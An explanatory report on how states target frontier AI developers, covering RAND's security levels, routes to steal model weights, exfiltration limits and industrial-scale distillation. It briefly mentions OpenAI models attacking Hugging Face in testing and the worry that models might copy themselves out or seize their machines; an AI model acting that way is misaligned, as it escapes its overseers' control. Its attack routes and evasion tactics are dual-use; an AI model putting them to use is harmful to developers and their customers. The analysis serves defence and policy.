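# State-sponsored cyber attacks, AI models' hacking capabilities and the security of frontier AI developers

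## What states want from technology platforms and AI developers

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below the third of five security levels, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). RAND (2024), the American research institute that devised the scale, designed level three to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the two levels above it are designed to stop the hackers of the leading states.

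Governments have been breaking into technology companies for over fifteen years. A state-sponsored attack is an intrusion that a government carries out, pays for or directs. The intruders seldom identify themselves, so security analysts have to judge who they were. This judgement is called attribution, and analysts usually make it with low, moderate or high confidence. High confidence means that the evidence is good and several sources agree, but it is not proof. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002, had used its programming tool Claude Code in a hacking campaign. Outsiders can rarely check such a judgement because the company that makes it often holds most of the records.

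Looser wording is also common. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. "Aligned" means that the hackers are on Russia's side, but not necessarily that the Russian government directed them.

Platform operators run cloud, email, software or network services that many others depend on, while model developers train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Some companies do both. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the Forum's members. Of these six, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run much of the world's cloud computing. A break-in at one of these three could expose a customer's files and a valuable model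 at once.

### Four aims of a state

Spying on users is the most familiar aim. An intruder who gets into an email provider can read the mail of many organisations without attacking each one. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are also already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

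A state may instead want the company's technology, such as source code, designs, or a trained model. RAND cites Operation Aurora, a phishing campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies. The company is the main victim of such theft, and it may lose a lead that took years to build.

An intruder preparing for sabotage gains access to a system and keeps it for a crisis or a war, when cutting off a service would do harm. RAND cites an American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US infrastructure. It also cites press reports that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of "implants", hidden devices or programs that maintain access. Implants can be used for spying or sabotage, so a defender who finds one may not be able to tell which it was meant for.

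A state can also use an AI developer's own products as tools, as GTG-1002 did with Claude Code. Hackers can open an account as any customer would and have the model write code or look for weaknesses in somebody else's network. Securing the developer's servers doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to monitor what its customers are doing.

### What an AI developer holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given computers and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may itself reveal. RAND quoted estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Once the weights exist, generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) costs less than half a cent. The developer would have no control over a stolen copy and could not refuse requests,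 watch for abuse, close accounts or get the copy back. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which gives a defender some chance of noticing the theft while the data is being transferred.

Algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods by which a developer trains its models, are far easier to carry than model weights, because an engineer can leave with one in his head. As a rough measure of their value, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a state one finished model, whereas stolen insights help it train its own models, including later ones, if it has the chips and the data. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

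Insights also leak in more ways than model weights do. They are recorded in code, documents and chat messages, and people give them away at conferences or over dinner. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A company may not learn of such a loss for years, if ever. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay of June 2026.

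States may also want customer data. People paste contracts, program code and medical questions into AI systems, and a government might want to know what a foreign ministry or an arms manufacturer has been asking. Like a breach at an email provider, the theft of these records mainly harms customers, and it does far less damage to the developer's technical lead.

States also want access to the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected users, through access that the company had given to a contractor. The developer can cut off such access and may have logs of what the intruders did. While they have access, though, intruders can use the model in attacks. They can also train another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation, and keep that model after they lose access.

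Since 2026 developers have also held lists of unrepaired software flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, 99 per cent of them still unrepaired on 7 April 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. A state that obtained such a list could use each flaw to break into other people's systems until the software's maker issued a repair. Flaws in encryption would be even more useful. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption methods, though not in the widely used RSA method. Neither company had answered requests for comment, according to The Standard's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption*. Arab News also reported that the NSA and two other US government offices judged that AI advances did not yet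 pose an immediate and widespread threat to encryption.

### RAND's scales of attack and protection

RAND used interviews with security officials, industry specialists and AI company staff to build two matching scales. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades an attacking operation by its skill, money and time, and each grade includes the capacities of those below it. Security levels (SL1 to SL5) grade the defence, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation.

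| Levels | Attacking operation | Plain example | A measure that the security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateur attempt | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor authentication for staff |
| OC2 / SL2 | Professional, opportunistic attempt | A skilled hacker who puts moderate effort into each target | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices |
| OC3 / SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | A disgruntled employee with access to the weights | A restricted software interface that makes the weights hard to copy |
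| OC4 / SL4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | An intelligence agency that can run over a hundred such operations a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5 / SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A state that makes one company's model a chief target | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

RAND compares an operation at OC5, the top of its scale, to about a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its requirement for defence in depth rises from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

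The protection each level provides is less certain than the numbering suggests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND identified 38 ways to get at the weights, including bribery, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Strong defenses against one don't make up for weak defenses against another, so a developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights through bribery.

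The scale is also limited to the theft or imitation of a developer's model weights, and RAND excluded the misuse of legitimate access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights, with 44 routes of attack. They note that a company might reasonably keep its weights at level four and its insights at level two. A developer's rating for weights therefore does not show how safe its methods or its customers' records are.

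### The argument at issue

Much of the case for more security comes down to a short argument:

1. Capable models are worth stealing.
2. Capable models help attackers.
3. Therefore model developers and platform operators must spend more on security.

Mythos shows why a state might want to steal a model. Finding unknown flaws in software used to take rare expertise, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who could ask the model to look for them. A state with the weights could do the same without anyone monitoring its use. The value of the theft would depend on how long the model stayed ahead. If a comparable open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run) appeared three months later, the state would have had a three-month advantage.

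Technology companies themselves say that AI models help attackers. Anthropic's September report found that AI had removed the skill advantage that once separated state hackers from lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories expected such attacks to grow in number and complexity, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

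A narrowing gap between criminals and states is evidence that weak attackers have improved, but it does not show how much strong attackers gain from AI. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, a figure that RAND repeats. A service of that size may gain speed and volume from AI more than new skills. The signatories also wrote that AI already gives defenders new ways to repair old weaknesses, so help for attackers does not by itself mean that they gain an advantage over defenders.

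Someone who accepts both premises still has to decide which defences to spend the money on, because a hostile customer can do harm without access to the weights, and a bribed engineer is not stopped by closer checks on customers. People in the field are divided among four views of what developers should guard against first.

- Some hold that developers must secure their models against the most capable states, because a stolen set of weights cannot be recalled and the strongest defences take years to build.
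- Others think copying through accounts is the larger loss, since a rival can train its own model on another's answers without ever touching the weights.
- A more practical school puts ordinary weaknesses and the developers' own AI agents first, and can point to the bug-hunters who used Claude to break into ChatGPT, as reported by Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, and to the OpenAI models that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during internal testing, an incident covered by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*.
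- Sceptics consider the threat overstated and doubt that AI has yet added as much to real attacks as the warnings imply.

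## The view that models must be secured against the most capable states

People who want models secured against the most capable states point out that a developer cannot take back stolen weights. The loss also grows as models improve, since the same break-in yields a better model each year. Some of the strongest defences are buildings and special hardware, which a company cannot get within a month of finding that it needs them.

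Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, thinks the work should start now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that if American national security came to depend on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to protect them. Lisa Thiergart made a similar case in *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and model weights. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years.

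### A theft that nobody can undo

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND did not blame a state for either leak. It concluded that once any model is public, securing a particular copy no longer has any value.

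RAND concentrated on the weights because they combine everything that went into a model. Training GPT-4 would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years, and it is rumoured to have used more than 10 terabytes of data. A thief who gets the weights avoids paying for the training, which would still be necessary with only the design or the data. As Thiergart points out, the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

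A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that AI models are quickly becoming more valuable to steal. Three OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, tried to break into a cyber range, a simulated company network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a routing mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't predict how they would perform against a well-staffed company. But a thief would also have the model without its safeguards, and a state that stole Astra would get a much better hacking tool than one that stole Sol.

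Thiergart argues that American developers need expensive security to prevent sabotage, even if Chinese developers are catching up, partly with open-weight models, and will soon have similar technology anyway. She expects AI models to take over much of AI research. Progress could then speed up sharply, and two closely matched developers would each have a strong reason to damage the other's work. An intruder might corrupt the training data, or alter the model so that it underperforms slightly and wastes computing power for months before anyone notices. She thinks that a leading developer sabotaged at that stage might never regain its position. She also notes that other countries besides China have capable hackers.

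The answer works only if research accelerates in that way. Thiergart was speaking in May 2025, when she thought human-level AI might be less than two years away. The answer also goes beyond the evidence in RAND's 2024 report, which did not cover protecting a model from alteration. Many of the defences against theft would also help here, since an intruder who cannot reach the weights cannot change them. A limit on outgoing data would not help, because a saboteur needs to send very little out.

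### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND compiled its list of 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, from published work and interviews with 32 people. These included 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security, and six government security specialists. For each suggested route, the team looked for proof that somebody had used it against a real digital system. When they found none, they kept the route if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to cases that are not public. Nevo's essay sorts the routes into nine groups.

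| Group | What the attacker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Makes the developer's computers run the attacker's program | Using a flaw for which a repair exists but which the developer has not yet patched; using a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker |
| Compromising credentials | Logs in as someone with a right to be there | Tricking an employee out of a password; cracking one by brute force |
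| Undermining access control | Attacks the system that decides who may enter | Breaking the encryption; planting a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finds a place that the defences do not cover | A wrongly configured server; a second, less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific routes | Exploits the model or the software that runs it | A prompt that makes the system execute code; distillation |
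| Unusual access to data or networks | Picks up data without logging in | Wiretaps; reading the signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | Goes to the machines | Planting a portable device; an armed break-in; a military takeover |
| Supply chain | Comes in through a supplier | Tampered equipment; outside code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | Works through people | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

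Twelve of the 38 routes are physical or human, so a developer cannot move up the scale with better software alone. Software is also hard to secure. Nevo writes that the code at a leading developer can run to billions of lines, and an intruder may need only one unknown flaw.

RAND also scored how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker. The scores are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, although RAND encouraged them to say where they disagreed and later brought them together in workshops. The scores are a good guide to what informed people worry about, but they do not measure how often each route succeeds, and nobody outside the intelligence services has the records needed to measure that.

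### What each of the upper levels adds

In RAND's benchmarks, as it calls its lists of recommended measures, the move to SL3 relies on the fact that hardly anyone who uses a model needs to read its weights. Customers and most of the developer's own staff need only its answers. The developer can therefore put the weights behind a restricted interface that accepts a prompt and returns an output but offers no command for copying the file. An employee with a grudge can still misuse the model, but he can't steal the weights unless he first defeats the interface.

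SL4 includes a hardware limit on outgoing data in case an attacker defeats the interface. An intelligence agency may well find a flaw in the interface or the operating system beneath it, and could then change any rule the software enforces. The hardware limit is outside that software, so even an attacker who controlled every program on the inside would still have to send terabytes of data over a slow connection.

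SL5 requires an isolated network, which engineers call an air gap. Nevo would use it for the most flexible kinds of access to highly sensitive material, which researchers need to inspect and alter a model's internals. An air gap does not give complete protection, since RAND's list includes digital ways of reaching isolated networks. This is one reason SL5 calls for so many independent layers.

The isolation creates a commercial problem. RAND assumed that a frontier model has to be available online for most of its uses, and admitted that this makes it hard to isolate. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep serving customers at SL5. If it can't, SL5 is only for models that a company has decided not to sell yet or copies that a government runs for itself, and the products that bring in revenue will be secured at a lower level.

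### How long it takes to copy a model

Limiting the rate of outgoing data can lengthen the time needed to steal a model from hours to months. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored as one byte, or eight bits. The file is then 8 trillion bits long. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

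An intruder who can copy the whole model in 2.2 hours could finish on a Sunday night, before anyone has looked at the logs. If the limit stretches the copying to 93 days, the intruder has to stay hidden through software updates, staff changes and routine checks, and the developer may replace the model in the meantime. Theft remains possible, but the limit gives the people monitoring the network time to notice it, so it helps little if nobody is monitoring.

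Text takes up very little room, so a developer can work within such a limit. At about six bytes a word, 1 megabit per second carries some 20,000 words every second, which would be plenty for a research team but not for a popular product. A million people each receiving five words a second need about 240 megabits per second in total, and at that rate a thief could extract the whole model in a little over nine hours. Taking the entire connection would cut off the customers and reveal the theft. Taking 1 per cent of it would require about 39 days but be much harder to detect. A developer with many customers would do better to divide the service among many separate clusters of machines, each with its own small allowance, though every extra cluster holds another copy of the weights.

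The 93-day figure also depends on the thief wanting a perfect copy. A thief who accepted somewhat worse answers could compress the model to half a byte per parameter before sending it and finish in 46 days. Using two unguarded connections would halve the time again.

Several of the routes RAND describes avoid the limit. A technician can carry a disk out of the building without using the network. An intruder may find a second copy of the weights on a system with no limit, or bribe the person who is allowed to change the setting. Distillation also gets through, because the thief collects ordinary answers, which the limit is designed to allow.

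### Buildings and hardware that take years

The first revision of a standard for SL5 is dated May 2026. It has 43 requirements in ten families and aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on what a developer has to plan years in advance and could not add at short notice if the need became urgent: building the facility, procuring the hardware, and developing an organisation that can run both. Some of the requirements are far from present practice, and some approximate abilities that only governments currently have.

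Some of the measures that supporters of SL5 propose, such as shielding, help explain why it would take years to reach. Computers give off faint signals as they work, and a listener with the right equipment can reconstruct data from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielded, isolated facilities among the measures for the top two levels of their scale for algorithmic insights. Because shielding is part of the room, it is much cheaper to install before the machines arrive than after.

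Tamper-resistant hardware takes even longer, because chip companies finalize their designs well before anyone installs the chips. Nevo wants the American government to share some of its anti-tamper technology, which it has so far been reluctant to do, and to fund new security components at least until they have moved from the laboratory towards commercial use. Such components would matter most against insiders, who have a legitimate reason to be near the machines.

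The supply chain is even harder to secure. Nevo proposes that the US Department of Commerce track each component from factory to data centre, including its shipping route and the places along the way where someone could tamper with it. Thiergart doesn't think there is time to bring production back to the United States, so she would accept foreign parts and add other controls to compensate.

Her main principle is that developers should radically simplify the software and hardware on which they train models, because a more complicated system has more places to attack. This would require less construction and more change in developers' habits. Nobody has yet shown what such a system would look like. Thiergart counted it among the unsolved problems of SL5, and said that the whole field was probably about three years late.

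### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

The measures described so far protect a large file in a known place, but algorithmic insights are scattered across code, messages and people's memories. Thiergart remarks that such a secret may come down to a couple of lines of code. Even several pages of text, about 10 kilobytes, would pass through the 1-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second, and someone who remembers the idea could share it without using the connection at all.

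Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their protection around compartmentalisation, dividing people, information and systems so that few employees know the whole of anything important. The 44 routes of attack they list include conversations, and screens that visitors can see. They treat protecting the insights as an addition to protecting the weights. Their first two security levels consist of ordinary good practice and impose little burden. At the third, a developer formally classifies its data, segments its network, checks its suppliers and runs a programme to detect disloyal staff. They believe an AI company could do all this and still be recognisable as a company.

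The measures at the top two levels include vetting researchers to government standards and restricting their travel and whom they may talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, because a company can restrict access to a file without disrupting most of its staff, whereas everyone works with ideas every day. Thiergart went further and called the loss of productivity from extreme compartmentalisation, of the kind usual in secret American government programmes, prohibitive for the AI industry.

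This is the best objection to the view, and the view's supporters concede much of it. Researchers can't improve on a colleague's method if they don't hear about it, and a developer that falls behind because of secrecy soon has less worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each security level would require and leave the company to decide which ideas are worth it, without claiming that every insight deserves the top level. A sensible company might guard a few training methods very closely and let the rest circulate, although it would have to know in advance which ones will matter.

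Ideas leak easily, which also weakens the case for extreme protection of the weights, at least against a state with plenty of chips. Such a state could learn the methods through informal conversation and train its own model, though stealing the weights would save it the time and computing power needed for training. For a state short of chips, the weights remain more valuable than the methods.

### Where the developers stand

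Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on estimates. On 30 May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3, that a few advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. By June 2026 the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3. The reviews that the Financial Times described in December 2026 placed Anthropic and OpenAI at level three or just below.

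Thiergart's statement and the December reviews together suggest slow progress, perhaps one level in a year and a half, but they don't measure the same thing. Thiergart was describing most frontier developers, based on her own dealings with them, while the reviews covered only two. EconoTimes reports that the reviewers used RAND's standards, but it doesn't name them or describe their tests. The rating it reports applies to the companies, while the warning that state hackers could get in applies to their AI systems.

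The Financial Times described the systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers and said their misuse could be catastrophic. Unless the reviewers broke in or found signs that someone else had, "highly vulnerable" may only restate the level-three rating, because any company at that level is open to such hackers by definition. A published account of the reviewers' method would show whether the description rests on more than the rating.

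Nevo expects AI models to strengthen adversaries with few resources, and thinks defenders will adopt the new tools more slowly because they have to evaluate, approve and coordinate changes to critical systems. The measures RAND listed for SL3 in 2024 were meant to stop criminals with the capabilities they had then. If a gang can now do what only an intelligence agency could do in 2024, a company that has implemented every measure on the list may be less protected than its rating implies.

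### Who pays, and whether a company can do it alone

Nevo gives two reasons why developers spend too little on security when left to themselves. Developers bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Developers are also racing one another, so a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. The published commitments that Nevo examined were weak. Google DeepMind planned no more than SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

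Anthropic, at least, has made stronger promises since then. Its February 2026 policy names SL4 and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi. Recommending this to the industry is a weaker commitment than setting a deadline for the company itself. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that a company would probably need outside help to reach SL5.

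Competition has the effect that Nevo describes, but it doesn't decide everything. In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next major training run by six weeks and began moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Security was only one purpose of the delay, so six weeks is not an estimate of the delay that SL4 would require. The decision does show that a leading developer will give up some speed, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a delay of only six weeks significant given how fiercely the American developers compete.

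To reach SL5, Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national sprint under the White House. It includes several things that no company could do. The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would run quarterly exercises in which they attack important AI systems using unknown flaws, physical intrusion and deception of staff. Developers would have to quickly repair any critical weaknesses found. Intelligence agencies would share what they know about foreign plans and speed up clearances so that key employees could receive this information. The government would also help screen staff with access to sensitive systems, for which the rules at American nuclear plants are a precedent.

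Personnel may be the hardest part. Thiergart considers American clearance procedures too slow for the industry, and a very high proportion of its technical staff are not American citizens, some of whom may hold posts that a company could not otherwise fill. She wants a new kind of vetting, open to anyone who wants to work for the American side. She doubts that engineers would agree to move to the desert to live beside a secure data centre. She also wants developers to treat their own AI models as possible insider threats, because the models might try to copy themselves out or take control of the machines they run on.

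The largest item in Nevo's plan is the data centre. The government would first study whether one is feasible, then build small pilots that can run models but not train them, and finally build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. It would own the sites and operate them with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. The pilots would also be useful in an emergency. If a developer discovered after training that a model was too dangerous to leave where it was, it could move the weights to a pilot site within days instead of waiting years for a site to be built.

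Nevo answers the objection that this security would slow research by proposing that the country develop the tools and put up the buildings now, and decide later which models need them. This is a good answer for hardware and buildings, because an empty secure data centre costs money but doesn't delay experiments. It is less convincing for people and ideas. A company can't hold strict limits on who knows what in reserve and then suddenly impose them on researchers who have spent years talking freely, and anyone who has already heard their ideas will still know them.

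Waiting for certainty about SL5 would also be a mistake, even for someone who doubts that a company can ever stop a top-priority state operation. RAND's attacker classes are thresholds on a continuum, and most state operations fall short of the top one. Thiergart's most modest claim is that developers can make an attack require far more resources. An agency that can run a hundred ordinary operations a year has to give some up if stealing one developer's weights takes three months of undetected access and a bribed technician.

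## The view that copying through accounts is the larger loss

A rival that wants a frontier model's abilities can open accounts or rent them from a reseller, ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. It does not have to break into the developer's network. People who consider this the larger loss point out that developers can already count these exchanges. Anthropic has recorded more than 150 million that it attributes to a single Chinese company.

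A rival can also repeat the copying with every new model. Stolen weights become outdated, and the thief has to break in again to get the next version, but a rival with an account can just select it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

### How one model learns from another

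Distillation is an ordinary training method, and developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. They call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. When the teacher belongs to somebody else, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The student's developer gathers prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming.
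2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out the bad answers. It can run code to see whether it works, and have a model grade whatever a computer can't check.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers, a stage that engineers call supervised fine-tuning.
5. It usually goes on to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

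In step 4 the student predicts each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent, and 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average penalty. With enough examples, the student learns the teacher's approach to problems as well as its answers.

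This saves the student's developer an expensive search. American developers now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. During this training, a model tries many approaches to a hard problem before one works, and the student can start from the one that worked. According to the same article, a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's own most powerful model.

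Skills in programming, mathematics and the use of software tools transfer well, because good answers show the method and the developer can often check them automatically. Safeguards transfer badly, because a rival who asks only about programming collects few examples of the teacher refusing to help with a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards do not carry over to the student, while dangerous biological and cyber abilities can improve even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for that research and has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

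A small test of censorship in a Chinese AI model points the same way. The American company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. The new model said the evidence showed that the camps existed, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

People disagree about how much of the original model's ability a copy acquires. A White House memo of April 2026 said that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, and cites the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that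 also distils other models, treats the copied answers mostly as a starting point. It says the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

That would make the answers less valuable than one would expect from their number, but a teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which is what the scoring model does in reinforcement learning. Distillers also have Claude write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

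Someone who holds the weights is still much better off than a distiller. They have the whole model, including abilities nobody thought to ask about, and can read the probability it gave to every token it did not output, which an ordinary answer leaves out. A distiller has only a sample of the model's behaviour, and needs a decent model of its own and the chips to train it.

### The advisory of September 2026

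On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

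They judged that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. The companies get around American developers' ban on Chinese customers by using resellers who disguise where requests come from, and they spread the requests over many accounts and suppliers so that no single supplier sees the whole pattern.

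Some of the agencies' details don't match when or how the models were released. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could learn from without a false account. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's records support, although the agencies may have relied on those same records.

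The agencies recommended that American developers immediately look for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' more detailed advice, which is to verify identities more strictly and look for accounts that are active around the clock, that reach their usage limits as soon as they are opened, or that use a personal subscription at the rate of a large company.

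A developer can make the model's answers less useful for training by showing less of its reasoning, varying its style, or secretly passing a suspect's requests to a weaker model. It can also add controlled noise to the outputs, though this makes them somewhat less accurate.

### What 850 requests a day give away

Anthropic's counts show why the agencies want developers to look beyond single accounts. In February 2026 the company reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges, collected between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July, peaking at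 nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic makes these attributions with high confidence. In February it cited matching network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors.

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts and the days gives very different rates.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
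|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

The two lower averages assume that every account was open throughout. Accounts that Anthropic closed early would have been busier while they lasted.

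A rate of 850 requests a day is about one every 100 seconds. No person types like that day and night, but a programmer's AI agent can send hundreds of requests while working through one large task. A developer that banned every account above 500 a day would therefore lose some of its best customers. The lack of any quiet hours is better evidence of copying than the request rate, and so are the 3,500 other accounts behaving the same way.

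Limits on volume make copying more expensive. A cap of 100 requests a day would force a distiller that wanted to make 3 million requests in a day to run 30,000 accounts, each with its own identity and means of payment. But distillers have already used networks of about that size. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers.

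An account making 26 requests a day looks like an ordinary user's, so to detect copying the developer has to notice that many accounts are connected. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request isn't suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing also linked DeepSeek's accounts.

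Even this is of limited use against what Moonshot did. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed requests from its own customers to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers were asking real questions, so their wording would not look like an attempt to collect training data.

### Whether this is a state-sponsored attack

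A government that merely knows about an attack has not sponsored it, and the agencies claimed only that awareness was likely.

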